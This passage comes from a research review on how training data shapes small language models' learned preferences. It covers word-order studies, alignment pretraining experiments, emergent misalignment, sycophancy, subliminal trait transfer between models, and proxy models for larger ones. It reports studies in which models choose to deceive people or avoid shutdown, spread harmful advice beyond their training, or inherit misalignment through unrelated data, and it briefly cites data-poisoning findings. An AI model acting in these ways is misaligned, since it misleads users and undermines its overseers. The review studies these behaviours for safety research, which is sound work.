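The edits described so far change the training data but not the transformer, which might itself favour some word orders. The transformer seems to contribute little to the short-first preference, because Yao and colleagues' models had no significant length preference after training on randomly ordered text. There is a wider dispute about whether transformers learn possible human languages more easily than "impossible" ones, which no human community could speak. Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn both equally well, and that we therefore can't learn anything about human language from them.

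*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by training GPT-2 small on BabyLM and on altered versions of it, with five seeds for each. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence, some reversed them, and some moved the marker for a singular or plural verb four words further along. Perplexity was lowest for English and highest for random shuffling, and shuffling within small groups of words raised it less than shuffling within larger ones. Reversed text was only slightly harder than its English control, and moving the verb marker barely changed overall perplexity. But the models predicted the marker itself better when it came right after the verb than when it came four words later.

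Kallini and colleagues suggest that the models favour information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. This preference would come from the learner, but it would not be specific to grammar.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the difficult languages are more complex or more random, and that the models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. The first objection is clearly right about random shuffling. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so choosing one at random adds almost 22 bits that no learner could predict. The objection is less convincing for the languages that shuffled all sentences of the same length in the same way. That shuffle can be undone exactly, so a perfect learner would predict the result as well as it predicts English,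 and the models' difficulty must come from how they learn. But any learner that relies mainly on nearby words would have the same difficulty, so it is weak evidence that the models share specifically human biases.

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) repeated the experiment with nine languages and six kinds of alteration. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It learned the real language more easily in eight of nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when it reversed whole sentences. Perplexity also varied much more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions.

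The setup differed from the original in its tokenizer, corpus and training schedule. Ziv and colleagues accept that these differences could explain the conflicting results, but argue that a real preference for human languages shouldn't depend on such details. That is reasonable, but their count is also fragile. It includes only which version was easier on average, and the two were often almost identical. They report about 81 hours of computing time at roughly an hour per run, which suggests that they trained one model on each of their 81 corpora, so the seed could have decided some of the close comparisons. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* also used one run per condition and found a large gap in the other direction, with a final loss of 0.83 for natural text and 1.81 for reversed text.

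Languages that break common word-order tendencies may be more informative to test than impossible ones. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025), models often learned such languages more slowly but eventually performed about as well on some measures. For word order at least, the architecture may affect how quickly a model learns a pattern more than whether it can learn it.

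## Can small models show how behavioural dispositions are set and spread?

A behavioural disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as insulting people or giving reckless advice. Experiments on small models can show that a pretraining corpus shapes how a model later behaves, and which features of a task let a new behaviour spread beyond its training examples. We can learn much less from them about harmful behaviour itself, so the evidence comes from models ranging in size from GPT-2 small to 32 billion parameters.

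### Pretraining with labelled text

Web text contains insults, private addresses and badly written code, and standard pretraining teaches a model to imitate all of it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a different training objective could prevent this. They trained models with GPT-2 small's design from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens.

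There were three tasks, each with an automatic scorer. A classifier rated how offensive each sentence was, a second program counted personal details such as names and email addresses, and a third counted violations of the official style guide for the Python programming language. The researchers compared standard training with five alternatives:

| Objective | Treatment of the training text | Result |
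|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Discards documents with a low average score | Large improvement, but the greatest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks |
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence or line of code | Best overall balance |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of tokens in low-scoring sentences | Large improvement for offensive text, small for the other tasks |
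| Reward-weighted regression | Gives higher-scoring sentences more weight | Little improvement |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights tokens by how far the score exceeds the model's own estimate of it | Little improvement |

Conditional training uses the usual loss and treats the labels as extra tokens. The model learns how text continues after each label, much as other models learn from source labels, and users then start every text with the "good" label. In 4,096 samples, the average probability that a text was offensive was 0.0011 with conditional training, compared with 0.0141 with standard training. The conditionally trained model was slightly better than the standard one at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse on programming problems.

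Korbak and colleagues also tried standard pretraining followed by labelled text. The score for personal details rose from 0.0013 with labels throughout to 0.0018 with labels only in the second half of training and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. They then had another language model write prompts meant to draw out personal details, improving them over ten rounds. The model with labels throughout took all ten rounds to do as badly as a model given labels late did after one. Its score was still rising at the end, so the labels made the behaviour harder to trigger but didn't remove it.

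Some of the improvement may come from learning what the scorers miss, because the same programs scored both the training text and the results. The model has also learned to write offensive text after a "bad" label, so its good behaviour depends partly on the label it is given.

### What the corpus says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a related idea, that a model behaves worse if its corpus describes AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. Each run used roughly 9,000 times as much computation as one of Korbak and colleagues' runs and took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

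One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with about 9% of the documents replaced to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. In one set of documents the systems chose as their developers would want (aligned behaviour), and in the other they chose actions such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown (misaligned behaviour).

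The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered it two actions. They used 4,174 questions, varied the wording and presented the actions in both orders, so the method comes close to a test of choice preference. The synthetic documents were based on 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carried over to questions the documents weren't based on.

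| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions behind the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The second column of figures is more informative because each question in the first column had about 2,800 documents describing similar situations. The aligned examples also had a large effect on the questions in the second column, but the misaligned examples had no effect on them.

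All four models then went through the same later training, first on example conversations and then with DPO. When also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The model trained on text about misaligned AI now made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They trained only one model per corpus, so they don't know how much the results would vary with the seed. The test also involved only picking the better of two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

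Both studies found that pretraining text can affect behaviour in ways that later training doesn't erase. They also suggest that there are better approaches than removing bad examples. Korbak and colleagues got a better balance by labelling them, and Tice and colleagues' aligned documents often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it.

The results differ somewhat on timing. In the smaller models, labels worked better the earlier they began. In the larger models, adding documents only in the last 1% of pretraining was almost as effective as adding them throughout, even though it used only about a tenth as many documents. After later training, models given the documents only at the end made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout.

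### How long a disposition lasts

Dispositions learned from documents don't always survive later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% when trained instead on questions and compassionate answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the format may not explain the original gap.

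Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, appears earlier in training than people had assumed. Many researchers attribute it to raters' preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each stage of training in three families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before any preference training, models trained on example conversations already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

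One exception was OLMo 3, which agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time after training on the example conversations and 93.5% at the end of training. Yang and colleagues compared existing checkpoints rather than retraining the models on edited data, so their results are clearer about when sycophancy appeared than about what caused it.

### Emergent misalignment in an invented language

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to endorse extremist politics and AI dominance. Pretraining on aligned examples may not prevent this, since Tice and colleagues tried it and found no protective effect.

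This is a question of generalisation preference, because the insecure code fits both "write insecure code" and "behave badly". Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, asked whether bad behaviour spreads mainly to prompts on the same subject, which they call a domain, or to prompts that make the same kind of request, which they call a task. In ordinary language these are hard to separate, so they invented a language. The simpler of its two versions works as follows:

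1. There are 48 hidden "steps", each standing for one idea, like a symptom in a medical question. The model never sees which step is which.
2. Each domain uses 16 of the steps and a graph that gives the probability of moving from one to another. A random walk on the graph picks three to six steps, such as 4, 25 and 46.
3. Each step has its own small grammar, which turns it into a string of two to five tokens. The string can differ each time, just as people can express one idea in different words.
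4. A string that identifies the task comes before the walk. Each task has two rules for choosing the answer from the walk, called variant 1 and variant 2. In the "first or last" task, variant 1 is the last step, here 46, and variant 2 is the first, here 4.

The researchers pretrained a GPT-2-small model from scratch on 30 cells, one for each combination of five domains and six tasks. The answer was variant 1 in 40% of the pretraining examples and variant 2 in 60%. They then "aligned" the model by training it to give variant 1 in every cell. Finally, they "misaligned" it by training it on variant 2 in a single cell for ten steps, a total of 160 examples, and measured how much more often it gave variant 2 in each of the 30 cells.

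In one of these experiments, the trained task was "unique or repeated". Variant 1 is the first step that occurs only once in the walk, and variant 2 is the first step that occurs more than once.

| Task | Rise in variant 2 across the five domains |
|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (trained in one domain) | 84–93 points |
| Most or least frequent | 59–78 points |
| First or last | 28–39 points |
| Two tasks that combine or contrast positions | 11–21 points |
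| Majority or minority | about 0 |

The change spread almost fully to the same task in other domains, including one whose graph shared almost nothing with the training domain's. How much it spread to other tasks varied, from a lot to not at all. Almost all the answers still matched one of the two variants, so the model had switched rules rather than broken down.

Askin and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the tasks share, since the most affected ones also select a step by its position or by how often it occurs. Copying a surface habit can't be the whole explanation. When no step repeats, variant 2 of the trained task defaults to the last step, which is what variant 1 of "first or last" always gives. If the model had only learned to give the last step, it would have moved towards variant 1 of "first or last", but it moved towards variant 2.

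Another possibility is that the ten steps partly undid the alignment training. That training had suppressed variant 2 in every cell at once, so weakening the suppression in one cell might weaken it in others.

#### Similarity, difficulty and pretraining

The second version of the language has 64 steps, ten domains and twelve tasks, and the trained task was now "first or last". On that task, variant 2 rose by 21–37 points even in the two domains that were absent from all training. This time "unique or repeated" hardly changed. Spread between two tasks may therefore depend on which one the model trains on, although the two versions of the language also differ in other ways.

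The researchers then varied domain similarity and task similarity separately. They made domains more or less alike by changing how many steps and transitions they shared. For tasks, they used rules that divided the steps into two sets, and adjusted how much the sets overlapped. The change spread less as either kind of similarity fell, but task similarity mattered more.

This agrees with the first experiment, but the two scales measure different things, so distances on them aren't really comparable. The design also somewhat favours the result, because a task has the same two rules in every domain. A model that learns to switch rules can therefore do so in a new domain without learning anything else.

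Misalignment also spread further across domains on tasks where the aligned model was more accurate. This relationship weakened when the researchers adjusted for how strongly fine-tuning had changed the trained cell, and it is based on only six tasks. They suggest that a model handles a well-learned task similarly in every domain, so a change in one domain also affects the others.

Finally, they varied how often variant 2 appeared in pretraining, from 32.5% to 100% of examples. They repeated the alignment training each time, then misaligned the model on one cell.

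| Share of variant 2 in pretraining | 32.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest task: variant 2 answers in other cells | about 7% | about 15% |
| Hardest task: the same, relative to the trained cell | about 20% | about 37% |

On the easiest task, variant 2 made up 15–18% of answers in other cells regardless of the pretraining mix. If misalignment were just a return to pretraining habits, the mix should have mattered there too. There was only one model for each of the four mixes, so the result for the hardest task needs repeating with more seeds.

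### The same grid in ordinary language

Askin and colleagues built a similar grid for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). For each of the 12 cells, they fine-tuned a model on 4,100 confident but harmful answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Another model then judged whether each new answer was both harmful and coherent.

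As in the invented language, misalignment was usually strongest when the test task matched the training task, and the subject mattered less. In OLMo-3-7B, the average rate of misaligned answers over all 12 cells ranged from 24.2% for models trained on summaries to 62.7% for those trained on tutoring. Across training subjects, the average ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

The prompts may explain part of the task effect. Few harmful responses to a request to summarise a passage about mathematics would make sense, but many harmful responses to a question about a risky investment would. Prompts with more room for harm did produce more misaligned answers. The invented language avoids this problem because every prompt has exactly one coherent answer of each kind.

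It avoids the problem by leaving out harm. Variant 2 is no worse than variant 1, and the researchers could have swapped the labels. The small model therefore shows how a change of rule spreads from one task to another, which is a matter of generalisation rather than values. It can't show why bad medical advice might lead to praise for a dictator, because nothing in the invented language connects the tasks the way ideas about harm or bad character might in ordinary text.

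The two settings also shared a pattern inside the network. In the small model, a single direction was enough to cause most of the change in answers but not to reverse it. Adding the direction to the activations of the aligned version, at five times its natural strength, reduced variant 1 answers from 96% to 23%, while subtracting it from the misaligned version raised them only from 55% to 64%.

### Is emergent misalignment what it seems?

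In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation with a largely predictable reach, whereas some researchers attribute it to the model taking on an evil persona. They used the original model's activations, taken before any harmful training, to measure how similar each test prompt was to the fine-tuning prompts. The further a prompt was from the fine-tuning prompts, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to act evil did not show this pattern.

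The correlation probably overstates how well one can predict a single answer. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model. Their automatic judge's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.6.

Li and colleagues found more direct evidence by changing the format of the training data while keeping its content the same. They rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice. For example, a bad answer about donating blood became a function that checks whether someone may donate. These changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

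Format also affected how models changed internally. In one OLMo model, the direction associated with misalignment after training on medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 to the one for financial advice, where 1 means identical, but −0.04 to the one for insecure code. This fits Askin and colleagues' finding that the kind of request matters more than its subject, and it counts against the idea that a single "evil" direction underlies every case of misalignment.

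Response length can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared, and the model became misaligned again in the second round.

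Length is therefore a stronger reason to doubt claims about recovery than to doubt the original spread of misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. It could also have affected Askin and colleagues' finding that aligned examples from almost any cell of their natural-language grid brought misalignment close to zero.

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget its earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers to the same questions also did, to a lesser degree. Forgetting could explain why the upvoted answers had this effect, which harmful content can hardly explain.

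Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. A dataset may therefore seem more dangerous than another just because the model learned it more thoroughly. Comparisons between datasets need to match them on format, length and how well the model has learned them, though these findings don't show that emergent misalignment is unreal.

### Subliminal learning

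A model can also pick up a disposition from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. In one example described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model was prompted to love cats and then continued sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes acquired the same preference, naming cats as its favourite animal and writing in a cat-loving style ("Purrfect!").

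Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network a few extra outputs that stood for no digit, and trained a teacher to recognise digits using only the ordinary outputs. A student then learned to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Afterwards, the student could recognise real digits far better than chance, although it had never trained on a digit or a label. This worked only when the student and teacher started with the same random weights.

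#### Why the starting weights matter

A network with one adjustable weight, *w*, shows how this can happen. Suppose its score for owls and its score for a certain number both equal *w*, and teacher and student both start with *w* = 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *w* to 1.5, and so raises both scores to 1.5. A student that learns to match the teacher's number score must also raise its *w* to 1.5, so its owl score rises too. If a different student's owl score were −*w*, matching the same number score would lower its owl score.

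The general argument is similar. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the matrix that says how much each output on the student's training data responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

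$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. The argument covers only one small step and assumes that both networks start from the same weights. If they don't, their outputs differ partly because they started differently, and the same weight may serve different purposes in each.

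#### Later tests

Later work suggests that shared weights help but may not be necessary. Askin and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Draganov and colleagues that traits can pass between different base models. They also describe work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would predict differently.

In their own tests, teacher and student always started from the same model. Fine-tuning on one cell of the natural-language grid had made the teachers misaligned. The students then trained on ordinary requests in one of three ways. Some imitated the teacher's answers after a filter had removed harmful ones. Others learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each position in those answers. The rest wrote their own answers, and the teacher supplied only its probability for each token the student had chosen.

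For Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 52.1% of the time. Students gave them 29.8% of the time when trained by imitation, 39.9% when trained with full probabilities, and 41.2% when they wrote their own answers. Filtering harmful answers out of the students' own writing made no real difference. So a company that uses one model to help train another can't make the process safe just by checking the text.

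These requests were still quite close to the test questions, and a filter can miss slightly bad advice, so mathematics problems are a stricter test. Four misaligned Llama teachers averaged 83.3% on a smaller set of questions. Students that wrote their own answers reached 67.2% after training on the ordinary requests but only 24.5% after training on mathematics, which is still well above the original model's 6.7%. Training students to match the teacher's probabilities on the problems' reference solutions, which no misaligned model had written, still raised the rate to 21.8%.

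The teacher also determined where the misalignment appeared. In Qwen3-14B, students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring had an average misalignment rate of 52.8% with that teacher's own answers and 51.7% with answers from a model misaligned on sports summaries. With the sports-summary teacher, the rates were 16.4% with its own answers and 12.8% with the medical-tutoring model's answers.

Researchers still dispute whether subliminal learning in language models depends on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA. Askin and colleagues used LoRA for all their students, so their results can't settle this. OpenAI's models showed the effect reliably, but the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The digit network showed the effect without LoRA, so LoRA isn't required in principle. Small transformers trained from scratch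 could provide a cleaner test, because researchers could give teacher and student the same or different starting weights and train each pair with and without LoRA.

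## Which findings from small models hold in larger ones?

Training text that works better for small models mostly also works better for models of up to about a billion parameters. There is much less evidence that small and larger models form the same preferences, because few researchers have repeated a small-model preference experiment at a larger size. Most of what we know comes from proxy models, which developers train to predict how a larger model would respond to the same change in its data. Developers use proxies because they can train small models on dozens of candidate corpora but may be able to afford only one full-size run.

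### The argument for transfer

The argument that findings should carry over has four steps:

1. Small and large language models minimise the same loss in pretraining.
2. They have similar architectures.
3. Loss falls smoothly as models and corpora grow, so large models continue a trend that small ones began.
4. A change in the training text should therefore affect small and large models in similar ways.

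Small and large models share an objective only during pretraining. Chatbots go through further training, which weakened the effects of pretraining text in Tice and colleagues' models. Even in pretraining, the loss doesn't determine which rule a model learns when several fit the corpus. A large model might memorise exceptions that a small one has to cover with a general rule.

Similar architectures can also give different results. In Krestnikov's experiments with models of a little over 400 million parameters, the older GPT-2 design barely preferred correct answers to random errors, while the newer Qwen3 design clearly preferred them. Leakage may explain part of the difference. When trained only on correct solutions, the older design gave them 93.8% of the probability and the newer one 97.9%.

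Strong evidence supports the finding that loss falls smoothly with scale. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousand times less compute. But they also cite several studies in which such predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, and a preference experiment deliberately changes the data.

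Each corpus has its own curve, and two smooth curves can cross. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a common formula for the loss after training with an amount of compute *C*:

$$L(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here *E* is the loss that remains however much compute one adds, while *A* and α determine how far and how fast the rest falls. Suppose α is 0.2 for two corpora, and we count compute in multiples of one small run. The first corpus has *A* = 1.0 and *E* = 2.6, and the second has *A* = 1.3 and *E* = 2.4. After the small run, the first corpus gives the lower loss, 3.6 against 3.7. With a thousand times the compute, the second gives the lower loss, 2.73 against 2.85. The curves cross at about eight times the original compute, but one could not predict this from the small run's result.

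The conclusion is also broader than the premises, because average loss may respond similarly at two sizes while a particular behaviour doesn't. König and colleagues define the effect of a change *a* on an outcome *y* for a given training recipe ψ as

$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset)\mid\psi]$$

The effect of a change is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. A careful experiment on small models measures the effect in those models. Training more small models cannot show that the effect is the same in larger ones, so larger models have to be trained and tested too. Most studies that have done this tested whether small and large models rank corpora in the same order, which is a weaker requirement than effects of the same size.

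### What the direct tests found

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different corpora. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or books, and the other four came from programs that select training data. The researchers then checked whether the corpora that gave small models a low loss on six test sets did the same for the largest models.

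The losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of the largest models, which were trained with 175 times more compute. The smallest models used 370 times less compute than the largest, with about 20 times fewer parameters and 19 times fewer training tokens. Their losses still tracked those of the largest models on four test sets, but not on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

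The paper is inconsistent about how large the compute gap can be before small and large models stop agreeing. Its appendix says the main comparison used a model with 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute. It also calls the agreement at 370 times less compute very strong, and only slightly weaker on some tasks. It seems safe to accept that agreement is good at a gap of about a hundredfold, but where it fails is uncertain.

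Small models were informative even on tests where they did no better than guessing, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. Suppose a better corpus raises the probability a model gives the right ending from 10% to 20%, but the model gives a wrong ending 40%. It still picks the wrong ending, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its loss on the right ending falls. A small model's loss can therefore show the effect of a corpus before its answers improve.

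Small and large models agreed less reliably on individual test items than on averages. Their results moved together on most HellaSwag items but much less consistently on SQuAD. Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to choose training documents for the 760-million-parameter model. All the proxies beat random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once a proxy used only about a quarter of the large model's compute. Preference experiments often depend on particular sentences, so these results may be a better guide to them than the averages.

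The ten corpora also differed greatly from one another. A model trained on code will probably predict stories worse than one trained on web text at almost any size, so small and large models can easily give the same result for that comparison. They may do so less reliably when two corpora differ in only a few thousand edited sentences.

Magnusson and colleagues used corpora that were more alike, many of them different filterings of web text. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to one billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each pair of corpora, they used small models to predict which corpus would give billion-parameter models a higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

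Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves for different corpora cross, though real crossings were hard to tell from noise. Even at one billion parameters, changing the random seed could move scores by about two percentage points. They tried eight methods of fitting curves to several model sizes, which might have predicted the crossings, but none gave better predictions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size.

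Proxies also work well for choosing how much of each kind of text to include. *Olmix* (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.89 (1 means an identical order) between how mixtures ranked in models with one billion parameters and in proxies with at least 15 million. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) recovered much of the order at one billion parameters from proxies with only one million, but this result is less certain because it was checked on just 64 mixtures at the larger size. However, very small proxies tend to become inaccurate for mathematics and code because they have had too little training, according to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026).

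In the largest of these comparisons, *MergeMix* (2026) found a good data mixture with an 8-billion-parameter model and used it late in the training of a 16-billion-parameter one. The mixture beat a hand-tuned one, but the larger model was only twice the size of the smaller one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to compromise a model hardly changed between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

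### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at each model size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that developers adjust the settings to suit their data, so a small proxy model should predict how corpora rank after the settings have been tuned for each one. The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

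One study trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a popular web corpus, and on a version with more of the repetition removed. The original corpus gave better results at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the other version did better at the slightly higher rate. A researcher who tried only one rate would not have seen that the result depended on it.

An approximation for a single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in test loss is roughly

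$$\Delta\ell_{\text{test}}\approx-\eta\,(g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_{\text{train}})+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_{\text{train}}^{\top}H\,g_{\text{train}}$$

The gradients *g* measure how the two losses respond to small changes in the parameters. Their product is large when a step that helps the model predict the training text also helps it predict the test text. The second term depends on *H*, which measures how the slope of the test loss changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot, and this term measures how much that adds to the test loss.

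Suppose the product of the gradients is 3 for corpus A and 2 for corpus B, while the curvature expression (the part of the second term after η²/2) is 40 for A and 10 for B. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A lowers the test loss by 0.10 and a step on B lowers it by 0.15, so B looks better. At 0.01, the reductions are 0.028 and 0.0195, so A looks better. Reducing the learning rate tenfold shrinks the first term tenfold but the second a hundredfold, so at very small rates the order depends almost entirely on the first term, which ranks corpora much more consistently across model sizes.

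Wang and colleagues tested whether small proxy models rank 23 corpora in the same order as tuned GPT-2 Large models. When the proxies were trained at ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. At much smaller rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxy designs. They recommend training proxies at rates ten to a hundred times lower than usual. They also prove that very small rates preserve the order of datasets in random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, but the proof doesn't cover transformers. Their largest target models had one billion parameters.

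This remedy is more useful for choosing a corpus than for studying preferences. At very small learning rates, the ranking mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. A model trained this slowly may also finish training before it develops a preference that normally appears late. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers, for instance, the signal separating true from false statements appeared long after the model had memorised the facts.

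### Why test loss is not a preference

Nearly all of these studies measured test loss or benchmark scores, neither of which measures preference. Suppose a test set contains "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog" equally often. If one model gives the first wording a probability of 60% and the second 40%, and another does the reverse, both have an average loss of 0.71 on this choice even though they prefer opposite wordings.

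A small proxy model could predict a larger model's loss very well without providing any information about its preference. A likelihood preference depends on the difference between two log probabilities, and adding more text about dogs, for example, might raise both equally. The relevant sentences may also make up so little of the test set that even completely reversing the preference would hardly change the average loss.

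Magnusson and colleagues' results suggest that these differences are harder to predict from small models. For five of their ten tests, the raw probability of the correct answer in the smaller models predicted the best corpus more accurately than measures that compared it with the wrong answers. One of those measures divides the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, much as Krestnikov's aggregate share does.

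Even the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, was a better predictor than the comparative measures. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total shows whether a model has seen text on the subject. The comparative measures predicted as well only when the small models used nearly as much compute as the larger ones. It therefore seems to take less compute to predict which corpora will make larger models familiar with a subject than to predict which will lead them to favour correct answers.

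### What recurs inside models

Findings would be more likely to transfer if small and large models worked the same way internally. The best-known shared mechanism is the induction head, a kind of attention head. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely to come next.

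Induction usually takes two attention heads. In the phrase "cat sat", a previous-token head adds a record of "cat" to "sat". When "cat" appears again, the induction head attends to "sat" because it carries that record. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in how large models learn from their context, as well as in small two-layer ones.

Later work partly supports this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off the induction heads in three models as they predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it presumably had some other way to do part of the task. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

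These heads also appear at fairly consistent points in training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads emerged at similar points in every seed of a 14-million-parameter model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that both kinds of head formed within the first 0.3–2% of the training tokens in three models with different architectures, each with about a billion parameters.

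The evidence is more mixed for circuits, the groups of components that together perform a task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the overall method often stayed the same when individual components changed, and that larger models used more components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that some apparent differences come from the choice of test inputs. In each of five models, different inputs gave different circuits, but these circuits shared a core that accounted for most of their performance on the task.

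*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found that its three models used different circuits for tasks that combine several steps. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models trained on computer code and found circuits for the same concepts in both, but in different layers. With only two models, the study could not establish whether the data, the architecture or the random initialization caused the difference.

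None of these studies looked for the mechanism behind a preference. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the one behind their truth signal, and found that the behaviour recurred in a large model but the mechanism probably did not. A preference may likewise recur in a larger model through a different mechanism, so an explanation of the small model may not apply to the large one.

### Preference findings checked in larger models

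The clearest way to check whether a preference finding holds in larger models is to train them from scratch on the same kind of edited corpus. Most researchers have instead fine-tuned or prompted an existing model, which changes the experiment as well as the model's size and can give misleading results. For example, König and colleagues note that studies which repeatedly fine-tune a model on private text tend to overestimate how much of it the model would reveal after seeing it once in pretraining.

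| Small-model result | Largest model checked | Did it agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers beat random errors but tie with a coherent false rule (Krestnikov, 86M) | 3.08B, trained from scratch | Yes |
| The correct answer's share falls when the choice of false answer is predictable (Krestnikov, 418M) | 3.08B, trained from scratch | Yes, but the cause is unclear |
| An earlier false statement lowers confidence in a correct answer (Ravfogel and colleagues, one layer) | Llama-3-8B, prompted | Yes, but the mechanism probably differs |
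| A source's truthfulness extends to new questions (Joshi and colleagues, four layers) | Alpaca, fine-tuned | Partly |
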